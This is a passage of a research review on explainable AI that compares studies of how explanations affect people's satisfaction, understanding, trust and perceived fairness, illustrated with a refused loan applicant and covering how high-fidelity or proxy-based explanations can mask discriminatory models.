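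Buçinca and colleagues think effort explains the reversal. People predicting the AI's decision had to study the explanation, so they preferred the kind that took less thought, the similar meals. People judging meals could skip the explanation. They may have found the ingredient lists tiring and followed the advice, or taken a demanding explanation as a sign of a competent system. The researchers did not test either idea directly. When they asked 11 other people to judge meals while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar meals, like the people in the prediction task. Having to talk about the explanations may have made them pay attention.

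Someone in Ana's position may want to know whether staying at her address or borrowing less would change the lender's answer, and then her real task is to predict the lender's decision. Testing understanding by prediction therefore suits her, although these results are sometimes read as a case against it. Shymanski and colleagues make a similar point about their pension study, in which they wanted people to understand the system rather than work as a team with it. A bank that wants its loan officers to catch the system's mistakes should test them on catching mistakes. The point about attention still applies to applicants, because a test that forces people to study a letter will probably overstate what they would learn from skimming it at home.

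### Accurate explanations that people over-read

People can also read too much into an entirely faithful explanation. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues gave 200 people in the United Kingdom four kinds of explanation for predictions of disease risk: a bar chart of how important each factor was overall, a plot of how one person's result would change with two of the factors, a counterfactual, and the model itself. The models were simple enough to check by hand, so any misunderstanding came from the reader, not from a fault in the explanation.

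For each explanation, participants judged one statement that they could verify or refute from the explanation and one that they could not. They could answer "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The bar chart, for example, showed how important body mass index and insulin were, but not whether higher values raised or lowered the predicted risk. Participants were therefore correct if they answered "cannot infer" to the statement that raising both would increase the predicted risk.

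On the settled statements, people were right 85% of the time with the plot, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. On the open statements, people did best with the counterfactual, but they were still right only 39% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. They did significantly worse with the plot and the bar chart, although they rated these two higher for being easy to understand and detailed enough. People who drew an unsupported conclusion were also more confident than those who recognized that they couldn't draw one. People who got more of the settled statements right did no better on the open ones.

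This is some of the best evidence that satisfaction and understanding diverge, because Xuan and colleagues collected ratings and answers from the same people and every explanation was true. However, they tested each kind of explanation with different statements, and some may have been harder than others. Ease of reading can't be the whole cause, because people also did worse on the open statement for the model itself, which they found hard to understand, than on the one for the counterfactual. Ana could make the same kind of mistake if her letter mentioned only her address and she inferred that the lender had no problem with her income.

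### When oversimplifying loses trust

Several experiments have found that people don't always trust the simpler explanation more, so a lender may not have to choose between trust and understanding. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, recruited 17 people without a computing background and built a music recommender for them. The recommender found listeners with taste similar to each participant's, took candidate artists from them, and used 100 decision trees to predict which of those artists' songs the participant would like.

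The researchers varied soundness (how true each part of the explanation was) by describing either the real set of trees or a simpler model. The medium version was a single tree, and the crudest was a rule based on one feature, such as loudness. They varied completeness (how much of the system the explanation covered) by including or omitting information about similar listeners, the recommender's confidence in each song and a flow chart of the whole process. Participants listened to up to eight songs and said why they thought the system had picked each one. Their understanding score was the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones, converted to a scale from 0 to 10.

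Kulesza and colleagues found that people given the fullest explanation got three of the four highest scores for understanding, while most of the medium group scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the fullest explanation to overwhelm people and the medium one to do best. Most people given the fullest explanation also trusted it. The group whose explanation had low soundness and high completeness had the second-best average understanding but gave the three lowest trust ratings. One member of this group couldn't see why the explanation kept returning to loudness "and not using energy, or like, anything else". People given an explanation with high soundness and low completeness had some of the poorest understanding.

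Each group had only four or five people, and those who had seen more of the system had more correct things they could say about it. Sound explanations were also harder to read, because they included a sample of the 100 trees. "You missed a payment" is sound, incomplete and very easy to read, but no group in the study saw that combination. Participants also couldn't reliably tell unsoundness from incompleteness. Their ratings of accuracy and completeness differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale, and people given complete but unsound explanations noticed a problem but wrongly thought the explanations were incomplete as well.

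Kulesza's participants also had several chances to notice that an explanation was crude. Someone who hears "loudness" given as the reason for song after song has more cause for suspicion than someone who reads a single refusal letter. If people notice crude explanations because they are repeated, Kulesza's result may hold for people who use a system every day but not for an applicant who deals with it once.

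*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) reports a larger test, with 286 valid responses. Participants decided whether tweets were offensive, first alone and then with help from a classifier that was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time, depending on the group. Some groups saw the four words that had most influenced the classifier, some saw four random words highlighted in the same way, and some saw no explanation. The table shows the average trust people reported in a questionnaire.

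| Classifier's accuracy | No explanation | Influential words | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

None of the explanations raised reported trust at any level of accuracy. Explanations made of random words lowered it for the classifier that was right 76% of the time, and accuracy affected trust more than explanations did. The researchers also counted how often people abandoned a correct answer because the classifier disagreed. For the most accurate classifier, this happened in 36% of possible cases when people saw the influential words and in 6% when they saw no explanation. So people shown the faithful explanation reported less trust but overrelied on the classifier more. However, each participant had only about one opportunity to follow that classifier into an error, and Papenmeier and colleagues describe their behavioural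 results as ambiguous.

The random explanations used by Papenmeier and colleagues looked random. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, similarly found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans. Both results show that people penalise implausible explanations, but not whether they would penalise a plausible one for being unfaithful. Papenmeier and colleagues left that question to future research.

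Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (*My, my, how can I resist you?*, 2023) studied what they call bogus explanations, which sound reasonable but have nothing to do with how the system works. Eighty people guessed whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, then saw the predictions of a pretend AI that was right half the time. For half of the participants, each prediction came with a paragraph, written by a language model, that presented a randomly chosen line of the lyrics as the reason.

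Seven of the 40 people who read bogus explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 who read none. Chance could easily produce that gap, and the average rate of switching was 8% in both groups, though Spillner and colleagues describe the first group as slightly less willing to follow the AI. Among the 31 people who completed a trust questionnaire, those who had read bogus explanations reported slightly more trust. Participants mostly kept to their first guess whatever they read, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether bogus explanations persuade. The results do suggest that people are poor at spotting them, since some explanations praised the singer's delivery, which the AI supposedly had no information about, and no participant remarked on it.

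*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) varied faithfulness and plausibility independently. The researchers asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors whether they would recommend various image classifiers. Each explanation highlighted either the relevant part of the image or an irrelevant part, and came with a very high or very low score for its fidelity on similar images. Participants who knew the subject, such as doctors looking at chest X-rays, went by whether the highlighting matched what they knew. They tended to recommend a classifier with a plausible explanation even when the explanation's fidelity score was very low. Participants who didn't know the subject tended to follow the score, although not all of those results were significant.

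Loan refusal letters don't include a score for how faithfully they explain the decision. An applicant with firm beliefs about lending could therefore judge the letter only by those beliefs, which Herman worried might be wrong. Oversimplified explanations probably lose people's trust when people can see the fault, so one that matches what they already believe may lose none.

### Short by selection

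The one-feature rule in the music study was short because it replaced the real reasons with a cruder one, but an explanation can also be short because it keeps only the true reasons relevant to the question. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) automated this selection for software agents that decide what to do by working through a tree of goals, conditions and preferences.

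One of these agents fetches coffee. If a user asks why it took its own staff card, the full explanation has six parts, including its goal of getting coffee from the kitchen, the absence of a colleague called Ann from her office, and its preference for kitchen coffee over the coffee shop. If the user asks why it took its own card instead of borrowing a colleague's, only two parts remain: its own card was available, and it prefers using that to borrowing one. The method removes whatever the two options have in common. The remaining parts come from the same tree that the agent used to decide, so the short explanation is incomplete but faithful. Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees and found that the typical contrastive explanation stopped getting longer once full explanations had more than about ten parts.

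Winikoff then analysed responses from 104 people who had read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Those given contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than those given full ones, with median trust scores of 3.5 against 3.0 out of 5 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. When people saw both versions side by side, they favoured the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. They did not rate either kind as higher in quality.

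In two scenarios, people who read a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none. Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or complex.

The contrastive method can go wrong if it answers a question people are not asking. In one scenario where people preferred the full explanation, the software explained why the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it in the air. It left out that the pancake was ready to flip because that was true of both options. Participants had probably not been thinking about tossing.

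The obvious question for Ana is why she was refused rather than approved, and her short time at the address answers it well. If she is wondering why her sister, who moved the same month, got a loan, the address doesn't explain it, and the difference may lie in their incomes. A lender could state the comparison in the letter, or let her choose it, as Winikoff recommends. So an explanation can be short and faithful, and people may trust it more than a full one. We don't know whether they learn as much from it, because Winikoff asked people how well they understood the systems but never tested them. Even for self-reported understanding, the contrastive explanation had a significant advantage in only one of six scenarios.

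### Designs that could show a trade-off

A trade-off would mean that changing an explanation raises satisfaction but lowers understanding. The pension study does not show this, because better explanations improved learning while one measure of satisfaction stayed level. That measure was therefore insensitive to the quality of the explanations. The meal experiment comes closer. People caught fewer of the AI's errors with the explanation they preferred and trusted, but catching errors is different from understanding how the AI decides. The disease-risk study also fits the pattern of a trade-off, but its four explanations differed in format and content as well as readability.

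To find out what causes a trade-off, researchers would have to vary soundness and completeness separately. Kulesza and colleagues went some of the way, but no group in their study saw an explanation low on both, which is what a false one-line reason is. Ana's case shows what the full set would look like:

| | Complete | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound** | The real list, with −30 for her address and −5 for the missed payment | "Mainly your short time at this address" |
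| **Unsound** | The same list with those two penalties swapped | "Mainly your missed payment" |

The swapped list still adds up to −30, so a reader couldn't detect the error by checking the sum. The design would also have to separate completeness from length, perhaps by adding placebic sentences to the short versions to match the lists' length. Otherwise people might prefer the short versions only because they take less time to read. The study should also include the true but misleading "You missed a payment" as a fifth version. A group that receives no explanation would show whether any version is better than no explanation.

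Participants could then predict what the lender would decide about someone like Ana but with a long-standing address, and someone like her but without the missed payment. They could also answer "can't tell". If people rated "Mainly your missed payment" above the real list and then got these questions wrong, that would show a trade-off between satisfaction and understanding.

Experiments have to collect the ratings and the predictions from the same people. Suppose 60% of one group are satisfied with an explanation and 60% of another group misunderstand it. The share who are both satisfied and mistaken could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, and testing separate groups can't narrow that range. This share matters because applicants who are satisfied with an explanation they misunderstand have no reason to ask the lender for a better one, while those who are confused and dissatisfied may ask.

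The order of the questions matters as well. Chromik and colleagues found that people feel they understand less after someone tests their understanding, and in the pension study the feedback from the test may have affected the ratings. Participants should therefore rate the explanation before they make any predictions. At that point, like an applicant who has just opened the letter, they have not yet learned about their mistakes.

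## Experiments with people who receive an unwelcome decision

Most participants in the experiments on satisfaction and understanding were either taking advice from an AI system or learning how one worked. Ana instead received a decision she didn't want, from a system she didn't choose and can't overrule. A loan officer who gets advice from the lender's system can overrule it, and her employer loses money if she follows bad advice, so the employer has a reason to give her explanations that help her catch mistakes. With Ana, the lender benefits if she accepts the refusal, whether or not the explanation taught her anything, because complaints take time to handle.

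Ana gets no advice, so she can't overrely on it. Her equivalent mistake would be to accept a refusal that she had good grounds to challenge. Researchers can count such mistakes only if they know which decisions were wrong or unfair, and few experiments have varied whether the decision was. In most experiments, people also imagine a refusal or judge one that happened to somebody else, instead of receiving a real one themselves. But Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) note in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* that people react differently to a decision that targets them than to one they observe.

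### Disappointing grades on an online course

The best-known experiment with a real decision followed an incident in a large university class, where students noticed that some teaching assistants had marked homework more harshly than others. The instructor calmed them by promising to adjust the grades statistically, but they became upset again when the instructor announced the original and adjusted grades side by side.

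Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, explained both reactions with procedural justice theory, which holds that people can accept a bad outcome if they think the procedure behind it was fair. Psychologists distinguish several judgements of fairness, which Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) set out in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*. Procedural justice concerns how someone reached the decision, and distributive justice concerns whether people got what they deserved. Interactional justice is about dignity and respect, and informational justice is about whether the explanation was candid, thorough and suited to the person. A student could therefore think her grade too low and still accept how her teachers arrived at it. Kizilcec predicted that explaining the procedure would restore disappointed students' trust, and that adding details of the outcome would undo the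 effect.

In the experiment, students on a free online course graded one another's essays. An algorithm then adjusted each grade to account for generous and harsh markers. Kizilcec analysed 103 students, who had also graded their own essays, and counted them as disappointed if they got over two points less than they had given themselves.

Each student saw one of three messages. The shortest was a single sentence describing the grade as the one she had received from her peers. The middle message added that the system had "adjusted for their bias and accuracy in grading". It also named the statistical method, an "expectation maximization algorithm". The longest message added the grade from each classmate and how the algorithm had adjusted it. Students then answered four questions about how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how far they trusted their peers to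 grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6.

| What students saw | Trust if the grade disappointed them | Trust if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Account of the procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Account of the procedure, with raw and adjusted grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

With the shortest and longest messages, disappointed students trusted the system significantly less than the others did. With the middle message, the two groups' scores were almost the same.

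The middle message was true but left out the grades the classmates had given and how far the algorithm had moved the final grade. Kizilcec acknowledges that it also described the algorithm as a fair way to reduce bias, and that students may not react well without such a description. The message didn't contain the word "fair", but a student who reads that her classmates were biased and that the system corrected for it will probably conclude that her grade was fair. She may have been right, since earlier research had found that similar adjustments made peer grades about 30% more accurate. But Kizilcec didn't check whether individual students got the grades they deserved, so the experiment can't show whether their trust was justified.

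The result is weak evidence that simpler explanations persuade better. The shortest message did badly, and the most effective one named an algorithm that few students would have recognised. The shortest message was also inaccurate, because the student's grade was not simply the one her peers gave. It therefore differed from the middle message in accuracy as well as length, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of length.

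The groups were also small. Between 30 and 39 students saw each message, and only some of them were disappointed. Based on the published statistics, an estimated 21 disappointed students saw the single sentence and about 14 saw the individual grades. Kizilcec's tests compare disappointed students with satisfied ones who saw the same message, but people who cite the study usually compare disappointed students who saw different messages. With these estimated group sizes, the rise from 3.02 to 3.72 narrowly misses statistical significance, and the difference between 3.72 and 2.77 narrowly reaches it. The middle message closed the gap between satisfied and disappointed students partly because satisfied students who saw it reported less trust than those who saw the single sentence.

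Kizilcec suggests that the extra figures either confused students or drew their attention back to the disappointing grade. Students who saw the figures did rate their own understanding lower. But the figures also gave them something to object to, such as one classmate's unusually low mark. Trust scores alone therefore can't show whether students lost trust because they were confused or because they had noticed a real problem.

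Kizilcec asked other researchers to replicate the study in different settings. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (Orgill, Rice and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest recent equivalent in a real course. In an introductory computing course, 155 students explained in plain English what pieces of code did, and an AI system marked their answers. About half of them first read that the system was about as accurate as human graders, judged overall meaning rather than keywords, and was occasionally wrong. This group also took a short quiz on what they had read and saw the system's accuracy for each question.

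Those students rated the grader's accuracy at 0.90 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 0.59 among students who learned only that an AI would mark them. They were not significantly more willing to let it grade a test. Orgill and colleagues didn't look separately at students with disappointing marks, and the exercise counted only for a little extra credit. Their result fits the idea that a favourable account of a procedure improves people's opinion of it, but they didn't test whether further detail would have reversed the effect.

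### Imagined refusals

Researchers can recruit far more people if the refusals are imaginary. Binns and colleagues wrote cases in which a computer denied someone something, such as a loan, a promotion or cheap car insurance, and gave each case one of four kinds of explanation. In one case, Sarah doesn't get the lowest insurance price, and the explanation is that Claire, a previous customer with a similar record, had an accident the following year. The other three kinds of explanation were a list of factors with their weights, counterfactuals, and statistics for people of the same age or sex.

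The kind of explanation made little difference to how fair 325 people found the decisions when each person saw only one kind, or none. Another 65 people compared all four kinds for the same refusal, and they judged decisions explained by citing a similar customer, like Claire, to be less fair. Ana has nothing to compare her letter with, so the first result probably describes her better.

In interviews with 19 people, Binns and colleagues also found that some accepted a refusal more readily when they could see what the applicant might have done differently. One participant approved of turning a man down for a £5,000 loan because the explanation included alternatives, such as asking for less. A counterfactual can therefore make a refusal seem deserved, as well as help the applicant next time. But Binns and colleagues made up the explanations, so the ratings could not have tracked the fairness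 of a real system.

*A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl, 2021) used a model trained on real loan applications. In this pilot with 58 people, ratings of fairness and trust rose as people saw more information, though the researchers urged "utmost caution" because the sample was so small. In the full study, *There Is Not Enough Information* (Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski, 2022), 397 people read about applicants the lender had refused. Each group saw everything the previous group had seen, plus more. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how adequately the lender had informed them and how much they trusted the system.

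| What people saw | Adequately informed | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| The refusal alone | 2.71 | 3.01 |
| Also the factors used, with the applicant's details | 2.93 | 3.10 |
| Also the factors' order of importance | 3.30 | 3.43 |
| Also three counterfactuals | 3.68 | 3.51 |

In Schoeffer's study, trust therefore rose with the amount of information, although the last step in the table made participants feel better informed without significantly increasing their trust. In Kizilcec's study, disappointed students who got the most detailed message had the lowest trust. The studies differ in too many ways to say why their results differ. Kizilcec's students got extra detail about a grade they had really received, while Schoeffer's participants had lost nothing and got reasons and suggestions.

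Schoeffer and colleagues neither varied nor measured the fairness of their model. Gender was the least important of the model's 11 factors, and one participant who saw the fullest explanation objected to its use. That participant had noticed something a lender might prefer applicants to miss, but the objection would appear in the average ratings only as lower satisfaction.

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, also included an empty reason. They showed 4,250 people in Germany letters in which public authorities refused a refugee's transfer, a daycare place and admission to a master's course. Some letters gave no reason. Others gave only the empty, or "placebic", reason that the authority had followed the applicable regulations, and others set out the general rule. The most specific letters added either the reason in that case or a counterfactual.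 Half the participants learned that a computer had decided, while the others saw an official's signature.

For automated decisions, the empty reason raised perceived fairness by 0.30 points on a seven-point scale compared with no reason. The general rule raised it by 0.48, the counterfactual by 1.10 and the specific reason by 1.22. So an empty reason helped a little even where a lot was at stake, unlike at the photocopier, but real information helped much more. But when an official had turned down the student, the empty reason did as well as the specific ones.

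When the letter gave no reason, people rated officials' decisions 0.58 points fairer than automated ones. When it gave specific reasons, the gap shrank to about 0.2 points. Henning and Langenbach see such reasons as a way to make automated government more acceptable. They might be, but every version of a letter reported the same refusal and only the explanation changed, so an authority with a badly designed system could presumably raise its ratings in the same way.

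### Real and apparent fairness

According to procedural justice theory, people are more likely to accept a decision if they believe the procedure was fair. They form that belief largely from what the decision maker tells them. A lender can strengthen it by improving its procedure or by describing the existing one more attractively. If applicants can't tell which the lender has done, the theory predicts that they will be equally accepting in both cases. Whether their acceptance makes the decision legitimate is a separate ethical question.

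Psychologists disagree about why people care about procedures such as a right of appeal. Some think people value appeals because they can correct mistakes. Others think people value the right to appeal as a sign of the decision maker's respect, and would value it even if it seldom changed anything. Wang and colleagues compared these explanations by asking 1,919 job seekers in the United States to choose between imaginary hiring systems. If people want appeals only to correct errors, they should want them more when a system makes more errors.

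The promise of a human review after rejection made job seekers 15.6 percentage points more likely to choose a system, and a "meaningful explanation" added 12.8 points. Neither figure changed by more than about five points when the system wrongly rejected 30% of qualified applicants instead of 10%. Job seekers may have doubted that a review would work in a system that made so many mistakes, or taken the offer of one as a sign that the system was better than its error rate suggested. They read only that a review was "available", not how often reviews changed the result, so an employer whose reviewers upheld every rejection could truthfully make the same offer.

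People's ratings can still reflect real unfairness if they can see it. *Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) asked 160 people in the United States to judge software that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Some saw predictions from a model trained on racially biased data, and others from a version trained on data the researchers had corrected. People rated the corrected version as fairer. They also gave lower ratings to predictions that would have been different for a defendant of another race.

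Explanations that stated that a different race would have changed the prediction exposed the model's racial bias best, but only to people who already thought it unfair to use race. The third of participants who considered race a fair or neutral factor did not rate the biased model lower. The participants in this experiment were observers, like the laypeople in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), who rated a discriminatory hiring algorithm as less fair than a fair one.

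*Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (Gemalmaz and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments in which about 1,500 people played small-business owners. They paid 50 coins to apply for a loan and received 100 if an AI model approved it. They could also pay to try to improve their credit scores. In the first experiment, the biased model approved "red" applicants 20 percentage points more often than "blue" ones with the same credit score. Participants received no explanation of their own result, but after each round they saw a summary of the model's decisions for both groups.

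People in the disadvantaged group rated the biased model as less fair, yet they were no less willing to keep applying or to improve their scores. Lenders therefore can't take a steady flow of applications as evidence that people think the system is fair. Wang and colleagues similarly found that 7.8% of their job seekers doubted the legitimacy of AI hiring but still intended to apply to employers that used it. Ana is worse off than the players in one respect, because lenders don't normally send refused applicants a comparison of approval rates.

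### Choosing the explanation that draws the fewest complaints

Herman warned that developers who keep whichever explanation people like best may end up with an unfaithful one. In *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability* (2021), John-Mathews argues that this practice also tends to select explanations that hide wrongdoing. He introduced the term "denunciatory power" for an explanation's ability to reveal that a decision was unethical.

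In one experiment, 800 people on a consumer panel were asked to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500. They were all given the details of a real woman in a German credit dataset, whom the algorithm turned down but would have accepted as a man. The algorithm used gender for only half of the participants, and their list of inputs showed this. Within each half, people saw either no explanation, a full table of points, a bar chart of each factor's influence, or two counterfactuals. The counterfactuals were that the bank would have approved a loan repaid in under 12 months and, oddly, that it would have approved a larger loan of €3,000 to €4,000.

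Participants rated how fair the decision was, how much they trusted it and whether they wanted to contest it. They could also write a comment. An explanation had denunciatory power if people reacted worse to the sexist algorithm than to the other one. The pattern is clearest in the comments.

| Explanation | Critical comments, sexist algorithm | Critical comments, other algorithm | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
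| Table of points | 51% | 35% | 0.02 |
| Bar chart | 55% | 44% | 0.1 |
| Counterfactuals | 38% | 39% | 0.9 |

The bar chart also significantly lowered ratings of fairness and trust when the algorithm was sexist. The counterfactuals did not significantly change any of the four measures. Without an explanation, 55% of people criticised the sexist decision, and the counterfactuals reduced this by 17 points (p = 0.016).

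The argument about selection follows from these figures. Criticism makes an algorithm less valuable to its owner, so a bank has a reason to try all three explanations and keep the one that draws the fewest complaints. A bank that does this will choose the counterfactuals, which are also the least able to expose sexism, even if nobody there knows that the algorithm is sexist.

The counterfactuals could hardly have exposed the discrimination, though, because both halves of the sample read the same two sentences. John-Mathews included only things an applicant can change, which ruled out gender. The explanations were similar to the fictional lender's statement that Alice would have got the loan if she had owned property. Real lenders have the same reason to leave gender out, so the design is realistic, but the experiment doesn't show that counterfactuals in general hide discrimination, since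 one that included gender would have exposed it immediately.

The evidence also has problems. The counterfactuals clearly differed from no explanation on only one of the four measures, critical comments, which dropped. John-Mathews made 12 such comparisons between explanations and no explanation. If the comparisons were independent, at least one would have a p-value as low as the one for this drop by chance about one time in six. His figures for contesting the decision are hard to interpret. With the bar chart, 66% wanted to contest the sexist decision and 43% the other decision, which would be a highly significant difference between groups of 100, but he reports a p-value of 0.15.

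The table of points also has a fault, at least as it appears in the appendix. It gives men 39 points and women 37, and the pass mark is 210. The woman's details add up to 243 points, enough for the loan, but the text gives her total as 201, which is the total from the version without gender. Even if 201 were right, the two extra points a man receives would not have brought her to 210. Readers could see that the bank scored women lower, but not that this had decided the case. Some of their criticism may have been about the arithmetic.

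John-Mathews doubts that companies could solve the problem by also testing explanations for denunciatory power, because the result depends on who reads them. Among people who saw the table or the bar chart, 62% of those with higher education criticised the sexist decision, compared with 46% for the other decision (p = 0.01). Among people without higher education, the figures were 40% and 31%, a gap that could be due to chance. He did not test whether the two groups differed. If they do, a bank could test an explanation on the wrong sample of customers and find no sign of a problem.

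## How an explanation can make an unfair system look fair

The counterfactuals in John-Mathews's experiment hid the bank's sexism by leaving gender out. An explanation can also hide unfairness by citing a factor the system never used, and still match almost every decision the system makes.

### A wrong reason with 98% fidelity

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a lender whose model uses only where they live. It refuses all 200 who live in one district and approves the other 800. Of the 200 refused, 190 have short credit histories, perhaps because banks have rarely lent in their district. Ten of the 800 approved applicants also have short credit histories. The lender explains its decisions with a surrogate model that has one rule, that people with short credit histories don't get loans.

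| Applicants | Number | The model | The rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the district, short history | 190 | Refuses | Refuses |
| In the district, long history | 10 | Refuses | Approves |
| Elsewhere, short history | 10 | Approves | Refuses |
| Elsewhere, long history | 790 | Approves | Approves |

The rule matches the model's decision for 980 of the 1,000 applicants, so its fidelity is 98%. But it gives the wrong reason for every refusal, because the model would make the same decisions without the applicants' credit histories.

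The model refused 190 of the 200 applicants with short credit histories, so the lender could truthfully say "We refused 95% of applicants with short credit histories". But it would be false to say "We refused you because your credit history is short". Someone reading a refusal letter may not notice the difference between these two simple sentences.

The difference matters when the 190 try to lengthen their histories, for instance by taking out credit cards and repaying them for two years. If they all succeed and apply again, the rule predicts that all 190 will be approved, but the model still refuses them. The rule now mispredicts the model's decision for all 200 people in the district and 10 people elsewhere, so its fidelity has dropped to 79%. Predicting that everyone gets a loan would score 80%. The lender measured the 98% when short histories were still concentrated in the district, and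 applicants who follow its explanation change that.

### Why even perfect fidelity can mislead

Lakkaraju and Bastani used two factors, x₁ and x₂, to prove that an explanation with perfect fidelity can still mislead. People think a system should use x₁ but not x₂, and the two factors always have the same value. The system approves anyone for whom x₂ is at least 0. According to the explanation, it approves anyone for whom x₁ is at least 0. The two rules always give the same answer, so fidelity is perfect, although the system uses only the factor people object to.

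Lakkaraju and Bastani call the explanation misleading on the assumption that people trust a system if its explanation matches the decisions closely enough, includes the factors they want and omits the ones they object to.

Two factors rarely match perfectly, so a further theorem covers looser correlations. It compares the system, B, with the best model that avoids the objectionable factors, B₊. It also compares the best explanation of B, which may use any factor, with an acceptable one, E₊, which may not. L is the share of cases in which two sets of outputs differ:

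L(E₊, B) ≤ L(E, B) + 2ε_R + ε_A

Here E is the unrestricted explanation, ε_R is how often B₊ and B disagree, and ε_A is the extra error from explaining B₊ without the objectionable factors. In the lending example, "refuse everyone in the district" explains the model exactly, so L(E, B) is 0. A model that used credit history instead would disagree with the lender's model in 2% of cases, and the short-history rule would explain that model exactly. The formula therefore guarantees an acceptable-looking explanation that is wrong in at most 4% of cases, and the short-history rule is wrong in 2%.

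The result depends heavily on ε_R, which is small when other information in the file can substitute for the objectionable factor. High fidelity is therefore least reassuring when a lender has a lot of information that correlates with race or gender.

### A bail model that law students rejected or trusted

To test their assumption about people, Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked 47 law students which facts about a defendant a model should use to advise judges on bail. The students most wanted it to leave out race and gender and to consider whether the defendant had previously been in jail or failed to appear in court. The researchers then deliberately built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students wanted.

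Of the 47 students, 41 took part in the main study. Each saw either the model's real rules or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Fidelity | Race and gender | Past jail and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real rules | 100% | Included | Left out | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four factors | 98.9% | Included | Included | 10% |
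| Explanation with none of the four | 97.3% | Left out | Left out | 70% |
| Explanation with the students' preferred factors | 98.2% | Left out | Included | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version. The 9.1% is one student out of 11, and the 88% is probably eight out of nine. Even so, a gap that large would occur by chance only about once in a thousand times. The gap between 70% and 88% is only one or two students, so the study doesn't show that including the preferred factors helped. Students' trust depended on whether they saw race and gender, and most of the reasons they wrote down support this. They trusted the model despite an explicit warning that the explanations described correlations, not causes.

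In the figure that Lakkaraju and Bastani published in 2020, the model has six rules, and the explanation that persuaded most students has eight. It persuaded them by replacing the real factors with acceptable ones, not by simplifying the model.

The six remaining students questioned the model with an interactive tool that could show them, for example, how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. This suggests that questioning helps, but with only six people, the true share who would trust the model could be from under 1% to 64%. A tool like this also helps only people who think to ask about race.

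### Faithful explanations that name a proxy

Even if the lender replaced its false explanation with a faithful one, "We refused you because of your address", applicants might still miss the unfairness if they didn't know who lives in the district. If most residents belong to one ethnic group, the address is a proxy for ethnicity, meaning it stands in for ethnicity because the two are correlated.

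Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether people recognise proxies. They asked 350 people in the United States to judge whether applicants for small loans would repay on time, with advice from an AI model that favoured men. In the cases people saw, it predicted repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women. One version used gender directly, while the other used the applicant's university, and some of the universities were women's colleges. The researchers also showed some participants a bar chart of each factor's influence, taken directly from the model's weights.

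People who saw a chart showing gender rated the model as less fair than people without a chart did, but a chart showing the university made no significant difference to ratings. Some participants came up with an innocent reason for the model's behaviour. One wrote, "The applicant didn't go to a good college", although the researchers had chosen colleges with similar rankings.

Participants had not known that the university was a proxy for gender. Halfway through the study, Goyal and colleagues told some of them both that the model favoured men and which universities were associated with women. Those participants then rated the model as less fair, whether or not they had seen the charts. Those who had seen the charts also approved more women than before.

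Recognising unfairness did not always lead to fairer decisions. Before anyone received this extra information, people with charts approved fewer women than people without charts, even when the chart showed gender and they had noticed the unfairness. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations may help people rationalise a biased prediction. If so, a loan officer who can see that a model penalises women may still accept its predictions.

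### Persuasion by adding detail

People may also miss unfairness when an explanation surrounds it with true but irrelevant information. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) asked 83 people to judge whether law graduates would pass the bar exam, with help from a model that predicted every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. The model was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time.

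All participants saw who had developed the model, eight candidates' profiles and the model's prediction for each. A second group also saw figures on the model's accuracy. A third group saw those figures, charts comparing the candidate with others, and short profiles of similar candidates. The extra information was accurate, but none of it showed that the model used only race and gender.

| Measure | Most detail | Less detail (other two groups) |
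|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 82.6% | 69.5% |
| Followed the model when it was wrong | 89.3% | 75.3% |
| Satisfaction score | 34.2 | 26.4 |

The average trust score was 25.3 with the most detail and 16.8 with the least. The group that saw only the accuracy figures averaged 20.1, which did not differ significantly from either.

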